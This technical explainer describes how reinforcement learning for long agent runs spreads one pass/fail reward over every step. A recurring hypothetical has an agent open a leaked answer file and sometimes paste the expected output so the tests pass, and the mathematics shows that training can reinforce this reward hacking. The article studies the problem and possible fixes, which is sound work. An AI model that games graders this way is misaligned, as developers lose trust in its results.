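# How a single end-of-task reward is spread over the steps of a long AI agent run

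## How agents are trained on one final result

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using tools. It runs a command, reads the output, and chooses the next command until it hands in a result. Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more probable. On many tasks, such as fixing a bug in a large program, the only score is a pass or fail at the end, after dozens or hundreds of actions. The way the training method spreads that score over the actions determines how training treats each one, including an action that broke the rules in an attempt that passed.

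The *policy* is the model being trained, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A *step* is one turn of the agent, usually some reasoning and one tool call, and contains many tokens. A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) writes a trajectory as a sequence of triples (I₀, a₀, o₀), (I₁, a₁, o₁) and so on, followed by a final answer, where I is the model's thinking, a is its action and o is the resulting observation. The whole sequence receives a single *terminal reward* R, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the individual triples receive no rewards of their own.

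*Credit assignment* is the problem of deciding how much each step contributed to the result. Marvin Minsky posed it in 1961, long before language models, with the example of chess. A program makes a vast number of internal decisions before it wins or loses a game, and its designer has to find a way to divide the credit among them. He thought that an equal split works only where the decisions are largely independent, and that machines built that way are weak problem-solvers.

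### One group of eight attempts

Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls to repair a faulty program. It lists files, runs the program, and follows a few wrong leads. At call 90, it opens a file that somebody left in the environment and that contains the output the grader expects. At call 150, it rewrites the faulty function. After call 200, it submits its work, and the tests pass. Opening the file is an *illegitimate step*, meaning one that the designers would forbid if they saw it, whether or not it helped. The grader cannot detect this step because it only runs the tests on the finished program.

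The algorithm most often used to turn such results into training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced for mathematics problems. GRPO scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. Say the policy makes eight attempts at the repair and three pass. The arithmetic is short:

- The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, so the mean is 3/8 = 0.375.
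- The standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) = 0.484.
- The *advantage* of an attempt, which is how much better it did than a baseline (the group's mean, in GRPO), is (R − mean) / standard deviation.
- Each passing attempt gets (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29.
- Each failing attempt gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77.

GRPO then gives that one number, the advantage, to every token the model wrote in the attempt. For each token, training computes a ratio w, the probability the model now gives the token divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the attempt, and adjusts the model to increase w × advantage. A positive advantage pushes the token's probability up and a negative one pushes it down. A clipping rule stops the push once w passes a limit in that direction. *FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training program-repair agents at NVIDIA, sets the limits at a rise of 28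 per cent and a fall of 20 per cent.

So call 90 gets +1.29, as do the honest repair at call 150 and the wrong leads before either of them. If one of the five failing attempts contained a flawless diagnosis followed by a typing error, the diagnosis gets −0.77. If a failing attempt opened the answer file, that step also gets −0.77, but only because the attempt failed. Giving every step of an attempt the same advantage is called *uniform credit*. Yin and colleagues describe standard GRPO for agents as sharing one advantage across all turns of an attempt.

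Credit is equal per token, so a step with 600 tokens contributes ten times as many terms to the update as a step with 60. A short command that opens a file makes up a small part of the total, and that part is the same size whether or not the command was forbidden.

Liufu and colleagues give prompts and tool output zero weight in the calculation, and so does *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of training on long coding tasks. In the example, training therefore changes how likely the model is to produce the command that opened the answer file, the reasoning that led to the command, and any expected value that the model later copied into its own code. It excludes the file's contents as the tool displayed them.

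The exact numbers depend on the variant. *DeepSeekMath* does not specify which standard deviation it means. The figure 0.484 is the population standard deviation, and the sample version gives advantages of +1.21 and −0.72. Liufu and colleagues compare each attempt with only the other seven, which gives +1.46 and −0.80 for this group. Liu and colleagues restart attempts from saved intermediate points and leave some of the shared early turns out of the update, but all the turns they include from an attempt still get the same advantage. None of these variants gives call 90 a different advantage from call 150.

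The NVIDIA set-up has one exception. When the agent produces an invalid tool call or malformed reasoning, Liufu and colleagues replace the advantage of that message's tokens with −5, whatever the attempt's result. Training on a final result can therefore be combined with a penalty on a single step. However, software can detect a malformed call without understanding the task, so a well-formed command that opens the wrong file escapes the penalty and receives the same advantage as the rest of the attempt.

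The advantages also depend on how many attempts in the group pass. If all eight pass, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same is true if all eight fail, and Liu and colleagues point out that the long, compute-heavy runs on the hardest tasks then provide no training signal. If every attempt opens the answer file and passes, the update neither encourages nor discourages opening it. If only one attempt passes, the mean is 0.125, the standard deviation is 0.331, and the passing attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, twice that in the earlier example. So when a task is so hard that only the attempt with the leaked answers passes, GRPO reinforces the illegitimate step as strongly as it can reinforce any step in a group of eight attempts.

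One update does little to determine whether a step becomes more likely over training. The same step appears in both passing and failing attempts, so the increases and decreases in its probability partly cancel. The expected net effect depends on how the step correlates with passing.

### Why developers reward only the end

Liu and colleagues call training on verified outcomes the "de facto" approach for long software tasks. The reasons are mostly practical, since running a test suite takes little work compared with grading each step. In the GRPO baseline of Liufu and colleagues, each update uses 16 tasks with eight attempts apiece, so the tests have to run 128 times. Each attempt can include up to 100 tool interactions, so grading the steps would mean judging as many as 12,800 of them per update, after first deciding what a good step looks like. Yin and colleagues say most training relies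 on sparse rewards because denser supervision takes a lot of work to define and collect.

A test result is also easy to check, because anyone can rerun the tests. A persuasive explanation of why a broken patch ought to work doesn't change the result, though it might well sway a person or model grading the transcript. This is a real advantage over more subjective scoring, even for people who worry about illegitimate steps. However, the tests check only the finished program, not the steps the agent took to produce it.

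These points explain why the reward comes at the end, but they don't fully explain why every step gets the same share. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model to predict from each point in the text how well the attempt will turn out, which lets the advantage differ between tokens. *DeepSeekMath* replaces this model with the group average for two reasons. The second model is typically about as large as the policy, so it needs a lot of memory and computation, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when usually only the last token receives a score. Uniform credit was thus largely a way to save memory and computation, and it was developed for written answers to mathematics questions, which were limited to 1,024 tokens in that paper's experiments.

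Agent runs are far longer than that. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, puts typical agent trajectories at 10 to more than 100 turns and at 100,000 to more than 500,000 tokens. One set-up that the survey cites, on the SWE-bench collection of real software faults, averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reports SWE-bench medians of 39 to 42 turns for a 30-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 family and 70 to 74 for its 550-billion-parameter sibling. Harder tasks take longer. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long engineering tasks, the totals that Liu and colleagues publish for one attempt at each task work out at these averages:

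| Model | Tool calls per attempt | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 53 | 3.1 million |
| Kimi K3 | 115 | 10.2 million |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 129 | 12.9 million |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 136 | 16.6 million |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 148 | 17.0 million |

The token counts include input as well as output. An agent normally rereads its own history at each call, so most of those millions of tokens are probably the same text read repeatedly, and the model itself wrote far fewer. In an extreme case, *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark in which a user keeps sending requests and corrections, reports a session with 27 user messages in which the agent took more than 1,000 steps.

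All of these figures except the survey's general range come from evaluation runs. Training runs tend to be shorter, because each update to the model requires many of them. Liufu and colleagues cap an attempt at 100 interactions and 64,000 tokens of context, and Liu and colleagues train with 128,000 tokens. The 200-call repair is therefore fairly long for current published training work, though Liu and colleagues describe attempts of "tens to hundreds of tool calls" as normal for coding agents.

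The longer a run is, the less useful its single score is as a guide to any one step. Zhang gives the example of one wrong tool call at turn 3, after which dozens of correct actions receive the same penalty as the mistake. Longer runs also take more computing to produce each score. When Liu and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model with plain GRPO, each update used 256 attempts and took 3.77 hours on eight high-end processors. Any group of attempts that all passed or all failed added no training signal. Researchers therefore have reason to get more out of each trajectory, and the survey counts 56 methods, published between January 2024 and July 2026, that assign credit in some new way. Most of this work aims at better or cheaper agents, and whether it also changes what happens to call 90 is a separate question.

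### Helpful, correct, allowed

When uniform credit is said to reward "bad steps", this can mean steps that didn't help the attempt pass, steps that were incorrect, or steps that weren't allowed. These meanings are easy to conflate, but a step is often bad in one sense and not in another.

In the 200-call repair, the agent guesses early on that the fault lies in the date handling and writes a small check, which shows that it doesn't. The guess was incorrect but allowed, and it may have helped by ruling out one possible cause. Later the agent notices and fixes a second, real fault that the tests don't cover. That step is correct and allowed, but it is a *neutral step*, meaning that it doesn't change the probability of passing.

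The command at call 90 is technically correct and the file's contents are accurate, but the step's effect depends on how the agent uses them. If the agent works backwards from the expected output to find the fault, the step helps, and the repair at call 150 may still be good. If the agent pastes the expected output into the program, the tests pass with the fault still in place. This is *reward hacking*, getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend, and the final result is then wrong too. If the agent learns nothing from the file and solves the problem on its own, the step is forbidden but neutral. The tests pass in all three cases, and the step receives +1.29.

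Researchers have begun to measure the gap between passing tests and working soundly. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) mentions a scoring tool built to expose solutions that pass their tests despite a flawed process. But a flawed process is different from a forbidden one, since an agent can work clumsily within the rules or break them skillfully. Zhang makes a related complaint that authors use "credit" for several different quantities: a step's causal contribution, how well it predicts success, the information it yields and how plausible it looks to a reader. An estimate of one may reveal nothing about another, and none of them measures whether the step was allowed.

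Developers who address what an agent is permitted to do often do so outside the reward. Liu and colleagues let the model review its failed attempts alongside the test results and propose a better continuation. This review could easily leak the answers, so they instruct the model not to suggest that the agent look for hidden tests or grading files, and during training a judge filters out proposed steps that mention hidden tests. The reward is still either 0 or 1, so an agent that found such a file on its own and passed would get the same reward as one that passed without it.

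Any replacement for uniform credit needs an answer to at least one of the three questions. *Step-level credit* estimates each step's own contribution to the result, which indicates whether the step helped. A *process reward* is a score that a rule, a person or a model gives to the step itself, in addition to the terminal reward. It can reflect whether the step was correct or whether it was allowed, depending on what the scorer looks for. An accurate estimate of helpfulness would give call 90 a high mark whenever the attempt passed because of the leaked output.

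## What the mathematics predicts for a rule-breaking step

Under uniform credit, training on a single passing attempt reinforces every step in it, including the forbidden command at call 90. Over many attempts, training mostly doesn't reinforce a step just for appearing in passing ones. The increases and decreases cancel, and what remains depends on how the step itself changes the chance of passing.

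### The policy gradient

Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, start from the expected reward:

J = Σ P(τ) R(τ)

Here τ is a trajectory, P(τ) is the probability that the current policy produces it, and R(τ) is its reward. With rewards of 1 and 0, J is the pass rate. Training needs the gradient ∇J, which is the direction in which small changes to the model's parameters raise J fastest. The derivation runs as follows:

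1. The rule for differentiating a logarithm gives ∇P = P × ∇log P. So ∇J is the average of R(τ) × ∇log P(τ) over the policy's own attempts, and developers can estimate that average by sampling.
2. P(τ) is a product of the policy's probability for each step and the environment's probability for each response. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms don't depend on the model's parameters, so they drop out and leave R(τ) × Σ ∇log π(a|s), where a is a step, s is everything that came before it, and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes a at that point.
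3. The probabilities of all the options at s always add up to 1, so the average of ∇log π(a|s) over the policy's choices is zero. Developers can therefore subtract from R any baseline that doesn't depend on the choice at s, and the expected update stays the same.

Within a single attempt, every step has the same multiplier. The expected update at a point s depends instead on average rewards, taken over everything that might happen afterwards. Let V(s) be the average reward of all attempts that reach s, and Q(s, a) the average reward of those that take step a there. The expected update at s is then the average of (Q(s, a) − V(s)) × ∇log π(a|s). Q − V is the step's true advantage, and it differs from step to step even though each attempt receives only one reward.

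Shen and colleagues also show that removing rewards that came before a step changes the variance of the update but not its average. When the only reward comes at the end of the task, no step has an earlier reward to remove.

### Helpful, neutral and harmful steps

The point just before call 90 can be treated as a choice between opening the answer file and doing something else. If the policy opens the file 10% of the time, and attempts pass with probability 0.8 when it does and 0.4 when it doesn't, the pass rate from this point is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.44.

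A language model computes a score, called a *logit*, for each option and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to the logit. If an option has probability p, then the gradient of the log-probability with respect to that option's logit is 1 − p when the policy picks it and −p when the policy picks something else. The expected update to the logit for opening the file therefore has two parts:

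- The policy opens the file and passes: 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = +0.072.
- The policy does something else and passes: 0.9 × 0.4 × (−0.1) = −0.036.

The sum is +0.036. Failing attempts have a reward of 0, so they add nothing unless there is a baseline, and adding a baseline doesn't change the sum. In general, the expected update is p(1 − p) times the difference in pass rates, here 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.036, which is then scaled by the learning rate.

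The formula has no term for whether a step is allowed. If the agent opens the file and ignores it, the pass rate is 0.4 either way and the expected update is zero. The step still gets a positive advantage in every passing attempt, but the negative advantages in failing attempts cancel this on average. If opening the file confuses the agent and lowers the pass rate to 0.2, the expected update is 0.1 × 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.018, and training discourages the step even though some attempts with it pass.

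The comparison is between options at the same point, which can make the raw records misleading. Suppose half of all attempts get stuck and only stuck agents ever open the file, one time in five. Stuck agents pass 30% of the time with the file and 10% without it, while agents that don't get stuck pass 80% of the time. The overall pass rate is 47%, so attempts that open the file have a *negative* advantage on average, 0.30 − 0.47 = −0.17. Yet the expected update to the step is positive:

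- Stuck and opens the file: 0.1 × (−0.17) × 0.8 = −0.0136.
- Stuck and doesn't: 0.4 × (0.10 − 0.47) × (−0.2) = +0.0296.

The total is +0.016. Attempts in which a stuck agent follows the rules do even worse than those with the forbidden step, and penalizing rule-following raises the probability of the forbidden step. A developer who checked only the average advantage of attempts with the forbidden step would wrongly conclude that training was discouraging it.

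We can separate cause from correlation here because the policy chooses its actions at random, with known probabilities given what it has seen. Records from other sources may not meet this condition. Zhang constructs a case in which a hidden factor determines the action and every attempt succeeds. The records are equally consistent with an action that helps half the time and one that harms half the time, so no method that uses only the text, actions and results can determine even whether the credit should be positive or negative.

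### Equal advantage, unequal change

Uniform credit gives every step in an attempt the same advantage, but a rare step's logit moves more each time the step occurs. When the policy picks an option with probability p, that option's logit moves by (1 − p) × advantage. With the advantage of +1.29 from the group of eight attempts, the logit moves by 1.28 for an option with probability 0.01 and by 0.13 for an option with probability 0.9.

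The policy seldom samples a rare step, so the expected update includes the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability of taking the step. If the step raises the pass rate by 40 points, the expected update is 0.004 at a probability of 1% and 0.1 at 50%. A forbidden step that helps therefore spreads slowly at first, faster as it becomes more common, and slowly again once the policy takes it almost every time. If the policy never takes the step, training cannot reinforce it.

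The same factor matters within a step, because a command consists of many tokens. Once the model has written most of a file's name, the remaining tokens are nearly certain and their logits barely move. Training makes most of its change at the few tokens where the model could plausibly have done something else, such as the start of the command or the sentence of reasoning where the model proposed it. The number of tokens in a step therefore doesn't reliably indicate how strongly training changes the decision to take it.

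### How many attempts it takes

The figure of 0.036 is an average, and single attempts scatter widely around it. With the pass rate of 0.44 as the baseline, an attempt that reaches this point has four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability | Update to the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the file, passes | 0.08 | 0.9 × 0.56 = +0.504 |
| Opens the file, fails | 0.02 | 0.9 × (−0.44) = −0.396 |
| Doesn't open it, passes | 0.36 | −0.1 × 0.56 = −0.056 |
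| Doesn't open it, fails | 0.54 | −0.1 × (−0.44) = +0.044 |

The mean is 0.036 and the standard deviation is 0.156. Averaging over n attempts divides the standard deviation by √n to give the standard error, so the mean equals its standard error after (0.156 / 0.036)² ≈ 19 attempts. This is still weak evidence that the true mean differs from zero. The mean reaches twice its standard error after about 75 attempts.

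A 40-point effect is also very large for one step out of 200. If opening the file raised the pass rate only from 0.40 to 0.44, the same calculation would give about 1,700 attempts. Most steps in a long run probably have effects of that size or smaller, so their updates over a modest number of attempts are mostly noise. The probability of a neutral forbidden step can also drift up or down by chance. If the pass rate is 0.44 whatever the agent does, each attempt moves the logit by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.149.

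*Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, 2023) studied the effect of delay in a small simulated environment where an agent must pick up a key and use it much later to open a door. As the distance between key and door increased, the signal-to-noise ratio of standard estimators fell, and performance dropped with it. The key was just as important at every distance, but more happened between picking it up and using it.

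### Exact credit still reinforces the step

If a developer could calculate each step's advantage exactly, opening the file would get 0.80 − 0.44 = +0.36, and doing something else would get 0.40 − 0.44 = −0.04. The expected update to the logit is again 0.1 × 0.36 × 0.9 + 0.9 × (−0.04) × (−0.1) = 0.036. The standard deviation falls to 0.096 because chance events after the step no longer affect the update.

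Meulemans and colleagues go further and evaluate the options that the agent didn't take. Their *contribution coefficient* compares the probability of reaching the reward after an action with the probability under the policy as a whole, and subtracts 1. Opening the file has a coefficient of 0.80 / 0.44 − 1 = +0.82, and the alternative has −0.09. They prove that with exact coefficients the expected gradient equals the true one. For a simplified case with one decision at the start and a reward at the end, they also prove that the variance is no higher than with the raw result. The answer-file example fits that case:

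| Credit for the choice | Mean update | Standard deviation | Attempts until mean equals standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw result, no baseline | 0.036 | 0.259 | 52 |
| Result minus average pass rate | 0.036 | 0.156 | 19 |
| Exact advantage of the option taken | 0.036 | 0.096 | 7 |
| Exact contribution coefficients for both options | 0.036 | 0.041 | 1 to 2 |

The mean is the same in every row, so better credit assignment for the same terminal reward teaches the model to open the answer file from fewer attempts. It also penalizes the honest alternative by 0.04 each time. It helps only with forbidden steps that don't improve the pass rate. If a step has no effect on the pass rate, its exact advantage is zero and its probability stops drifting. A step that lowers the pass rate disappears sooner.

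Real estimates of credit aren't exact, and some methods meant to assign it more precisely add little. Meulemans and colleagues show that an older method, which credits an action for helping the agent reach a particular state, becomes identical to the raw-result method when every sequence of actions leads to a different state. This applies to language-model agents if the transcript contains every previous action, because reaching that exact transcript required all of them.

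A theorem by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell from 1999 supports the same conclusion for a broader class of step rewards. Researchers had long tried to speed up learning by adding small rewards for progress, a practice called *shaping*, and it sometimes backfired. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles and collect the reward again and again. Ng and his co-authors found a form of reward that avoids this. The developer chooses a function Φ, the *potential*, that gives each state a value, and adds to every step the reward

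F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state before the step, s′ is the state after it, and γ is the discount factor, a weight between 0 and 1 that reduces later rewards. With γ = 1, the additions cancel along the trajectory until only Φ(end) − Φ(start) remains. A cyclist who returns to the same place gains nothing.

The theorem guarantees that the shaped task has the same optimal policies as the original if Φ depends only on the state, F uses the same γ as the task, and, for tasks that end, Φ has the same value, normally zero, at every ending. The three also proved that any step reward without this form changes which policy is best in at least one environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) builds on the theorem and characterises the full set of reward changes that leave optimal policies the same.

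A running estimate of the chance of passing is a natural choice for the potential Φ. In the example, Φ rises from 0.44 before call 90 to 0.80 after the agent opens the answer file, so the step earns +0.36. If the attempt passes, the rest of it earns +0.20 in total, including the final reward. The two add up to 0.56, which is the final reward of 1 minus the estimate of 0.44 before call 90. Shaping moves credit to call 90 without changing how attempts rank, so if the best policy for the final reward opens the answer file, the best policy for the shaped reward does too.

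A penalty for opening the file can change which policy is best, because it isn't a potential-based reward. It depends on the action, and nothing later in the attempt cancels it. For the same reason, a badly designed step reward can train a simulated cyclist to ride in circles.

### What theorists have proved about step-by-step feedback

The theorem describes the policy that training would reach with unlimited data. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) examines how much data a learner needs when it sees only the final total. It compares *outcome supervision*, where each recorded attempt comes with its total reward, with *process supervision*, where each step comes with its own reward. The paper proves that, under standard assumptions, the difference in the data needed is at most polynomial in the number of steps, H. This contradicts the common view that outcome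 supervision is fundamentally harder.

The method fits a function that assigns a reward to each step so that the sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible. It then uses this function to fill in the missing step rewards and runs an ordinary learning algorithm on them. Errors on different steps could cancel within a total and stay hidden. The proof addresses this with states that many attempts pass through. If the errors before such a state varied a lot, the totals would vary too, because what happens after the state is independent of how the agent got there.

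The guarantee requires that the data be a fixed collection of attempts by one policy, that the true reward function be among the candidates, and that the data cover the behaviour of interest. Jia and colleagues measure this coverage with a coefficient C, the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the new policy takes an action in a state to how often the recorded policy did. The error in estimating a policy's value is then at most proportional to H^1.5 × √(C/n), where n is the number of attempts, with a further factor for the number of candidate reward functions.

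This result is less reassuring for long agent runs. Holding the error bound constant requires n to grow with H³, which is 8 million for 200 steps. Coverage is a bigger problem. The result is strong when many different attempts pass through the same states, but an agent's state normally includes its whole history, and two long histories are almost never identical. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when a language model's state is its full text, covering states and actions amounts to covering whole trajectories. If a new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to take each of the 200 steps in some attempt, the ratio of their probabilities for the whole attempt is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million.

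*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to learners that gather their own data, as agents in training do. With bounded coverage and suitable candidate functions, outcome rewards are again almost as good as step rewards, with a gap of roughly a factor of H. But the paper also constructs a family of two-step problems in which the reward depends on d features of the situation. In these problems, a learner that sees each step's reward needs a number of attempts proportional to about d², while any learner that sees only the total needs a number that grows exponentially with d.

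*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) also finds settings where step rewards help a great deal. If a model starts by choosing uniformly among k possible tokens, its chance of writing a whole correct answer of N tokens is (1/k)^N. Learning from step rewards depends instead on 1/k, however long the answer is. Training with step rewards can therefore find answers that the starting model would almost never produce in full.

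Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage function of *any* policy is a valid process reward, because maximising it yields the same best policy as the original task. The pass probability itself, Q, isn't valid. Suppose one route has an estimated pass rate of 0.8 at each of three steps and can't be improved. Another is estimated at 0.2 for two steps, because the policy behind the estimates usually gets the last step wrong, but the right last step is certain to pass. The pass rates add up to 2.4 for the first route and 1.4 for the second, so the learner picks the worse one. The advantages add up to 0.8 and 1.0, each minus the same starting value, so the learner picks correctly. Jia and colleagues construct a case in which rewarding Q loses a third of the maximum possible reward.

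In the theorems of Jia and of Chen, process supervision gives the learner the same reward in smaller pieces, with no separate judgment of whether a step was allowed. If the terminal reward doesn't depend on the answer file, neither do the matching step rewards, and the more precise feedback only helps the learner find the best policy under that reward sooner.

This could still discourage cheating indirectly. If better feedback teaches the agent to make honest repairs, the pass rate without the file rises. If it rises from 0.40 to 0.75, the expected update for opening the file falls from 0.036 to 0.0045. But the update stays positive as long as the file helps at all, and once the advantage reaches zero, training stops encouraging the habit without undoing what the model has already learned.

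### Where the derivation breaks down

The result that training doesn't change the probability of neutral steps assumes plain policy gradients, fresh data and many attempts at the same decision. Actual training departs from all three assumptions.

Small groups add more noise than bias to the updates. If eight attempts all reach the decision and each has a 10% chance of opening the file, none opens it in 43% of groups. The step's logit doesn't move in those groups, because the eight advantages add up to zero. In another 38%, exactly one attempt opens it. That attempt fails one time in five, and the update then usually makes the step less likely. GRPO includes each attempt's own reward in the baseline, which shrinks the expected update by an eighth before normalisation, but the update still has the right direction on average.

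Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the direction within one task with pass-or-fail rewards either, but it changes how much weight each task gets relative to the others. Suppose the policy opens the answer file 10% of the time on each of two equally common kinds of task. On hard tasks, which have a 5% pass rate, opening the file raises the pass rate by 10 points. On medium tasks, which have a 50% pass rate, it distracts the agent and lowers the pass rate by 15 points. Opening the file lowers the overall pass rate, so the plain policy gradient discourages it. But the standard deviations are 0.22 and 0.50, so after division the effects become +0.46 and −0.30, and GRPO with large groups would encourage it. Normalisation therefore favours forbidden steps if they help mainly on tasks that honest attempts rarely solve.

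The standard GRPO formula, as Shen and colleagues give it, also divides each attempt's contribution by its length in tokens. This can reinforce a forbidden shortcut that has no effect on the pass rate, if it makes passing attempts shorter. Suppose that opening the file leaves the pass rate at 44% but makes passing attempts half as long as all the others. Each token in those short passing attempts counts double, so the expected update is the same as for a step that raises the pass rate by about 25 points in attempts of the usual length.

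Clipping limits rare steps more than common ones. With the 28% upper limit in the NVIDIA set-up, training stops pushing up a token with probability 1% once it reaches 1.28% within a batch, while a token at 50% can rise to 64%. Shen and colleagues warn that clipping can suppress unusual behaviour for this reason. But it only slows a rare step down, because the limit resets with each batch. Ten batches at the limit would take the token from 1% to about 12%.

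Stale data are attempts that an earlier version of the policy produced. The ratio w in the GRPO formula corrects for each token's new probability, but not for how often the new policy would reach that point. The pass rates also come from the old policy, so training may keep encouraging a step that no longer helps. Shen and colleagues add that the variance of the ratio correction grows without bound as the two policies diverge.

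Shared parameters are probably the most important exception for agents. The derivation assumes that each decision has its own logit, but a model uses the same parameters everywhere and almost never sees the same transcript twice. Suppose one parameter controls a tendency to open files that look like answers. This tendency helps in one kind of task, with an expected update of 0.036, and is neutral in another that is equally common. The parameter moves by the average, 0.018, and the tendency rises in both. So a step can become more likely in a situation where it is neutral, because it resembles a step that increases reward elsewhere. Exact credit doesn't prevent this, since the update is correct for the task where cheating helps.

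Imitation learning does copy neutral steps, because developers collect successful attempts and train the model to reproduce them. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) contrasts this with reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own outputs after a verifier has reweighted them. In imitation, the update to a step's logit is f − p, where f is how often the step appears in the collected attempts and p is how often the model takes it now. If a stronger model opened the answer file in 60% of its successful attempts and the model being trained opens it 10% of the time, the update is +0.5, whether or not opening the file made any difference.

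When the successful attempts come from the student itself, f equals p for a neutral step, so on average imitation doesn't change how often the student takes it. For the helpful step in the original example, f is 0.08 / 0.44 = 18%, so imitation still reinforces it. But if a developer keeps only one or two successes per task and trains on them repeatedly, the student will copy most of what they contain, since there is no training on failed attempts to offset this. The claim that outcome training reinforces every step of a successful run is largely correct for this method.

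### Three remedies

The expected update is p(1 − p) times the difference between the average reward with the step and without it, where p is the probability of taking the step. Proposed fixes for training on long runs involve estimating that difference more precisely, changing the reward, or leaving out rewards that arrive later.

Most credit-assignment methods aim to spread the same end-of-task reward differently, by estimating credit for each step instead of crediting every step equally. This is expected to reduce noise, with fewer accidental changes to neutral steps. An illegitimate step that helps the agent pass still gets a positive update, and a more accurate estimate makes that update more consistent.

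*Adding a new judgement of the steps*, as a process reward does, changes the reward itself, so attempts with and without the rule-breaking step differ in more than their pass rates. A large enough penalty reverses the sign of the update, provided the judge detects the step. If it doesn't, the expected update is the same as before.

*Shortening the horizon over which reward counts* doesn't change the final result but stops it from reaching early steps. The benefit of opening the file at call 90 arrives 110 calls later. With a discount factor of 0.99 per call, the expected update falls from 0.036 to about 0.012, and with 0.9 it is almost zero. Meulemans and colleagues treat this as a defect of discounting because it prevents learning from long-delayed effects. An honest diagnosis at call 20, for example, loses even more of its credit than the forbidden command. MONA, a method from Google DeepMind,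 cuts off later reward and therefore scores each step immediately by how good an overseer expects it to be.

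## Benchmark experiments that spread the result unevenly over steps

Seven methods for assigning credit to single steps, some newer than Zhang's survey, differ in where they get information about each step. They use other attempts at the same task, the finished attempt itself, the program that graded it, or a second model.

Researchers tested all seven on the same two benchmarks, ALFWorld and WebShop. In ALFWorld, the agent does household tasks through text, such as heating an egg and putting it on the countertop, and has to discover what the rooms contain. WebShop simulates a shopping site where the agent must buy a product that matches an instruction, including its price limit and options such as size. *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) allows at most 50 steps per attempt on ALFWorld and 15 on WebShop.

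ALFWorld and WebShop allow a much narrower range of actions than the 200-call repair. The ALFWorld prompt lists the commands available at each step, and WebShop accepts only searches and clicks. An agent can waste steps or buy the wrong product, but it has no answer file to open. The main results of all seven studies are success rates and similar scores, which can show whether a new credit rule changes behaviour but don't count illegitimate steps.

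### Comparing actions taken in the same state

In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), Feng, Xue and colleagues introduced GiGPO, which several later methods build on. It looks for moments when several attempts at a task were in exactly the same state and compares what the agent did next. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStep*, set out the calculation:

1. Compute GRPO's advantage for the whole attempt, A_E.
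2. Find the states whose text is identical in several attempts at one task. These are the *anchor states*.
3. For every action at an anchor state, compute the discounted return γ^(T−t) × R. Here R is the final reward, T − t is the number of steps left in the attempt, and γ is the discount factor.
4. Subtract the mean return at that anchor state and divide by the standard deviation. The result is the step advantage, A_S.
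5. Give the action a total advantage of A_E + ωA_S, where ω is a fixed weight.

Fan and colleagues use γ = 0.95 and ω = 1, as in the released code. Suppose that four of the eight attempts in the earlier group reach the same closed fridge. Two open it, and two walk away:

| Action at the fridge | What follows | Discounted return | A_S | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens it | Passes 5 steps later | 0.77 | +1.18 | +2.5 |
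| Opens it | Passes 10 steps later | 0.60 | +0.57 | +1.9 |
| Walks away | Passes 20 steps later | 0.36 | −0.26 | +1.0 |
| Walks away | Fails | 0 | −1.49 | −2.3 |

Uniform credit would give +1.29 to the action in each of the three passing attempts. GiGPO gives these actions different credit without a second model or any extra attempts. All its information still comes from the final result, although discounting favors finishing sooner. If opening an answer file made passing attempts shorter, discounting would increase the credit for opening it.

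GiGPO works only if states recur. They often do in ALFWorld, which has a limited number of places and objects. *TRIAGE* (2026) also tested agents on answering questions with a search engine. GiGPO had nothing to compare there, because each state contained retrieved documents that almost never appeared in another attempt. A long software repair probably has the same problem, since every edit and program output makes the state more unusual.

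Even when states do recur, the comparison can be misleading. Wang and colleagues describe two WebShop attempts that both correctly select the flavour "three meat" on the same product page. One completes the purchase in 8 steps in total, while the other goes back to browse more pages and takes 23. GiGPO gives the same correct click +3.33 in the short attempt and −1.51 in the long one. In an ALFWorld example, four attempts wash a pot when the task is to cool it. One of them recovers and passes, so washing the pot gets +4.13 in that attempt and −0.74 in the other three.

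AdaStep reduces the step advantage where it is unreliable. It multiplies A_S by a weight w, chosen separately for each anchor state to bring the result as close as possible to the true advantage in mean squared error:

w = E[A_S × A*] / E[A_S²]

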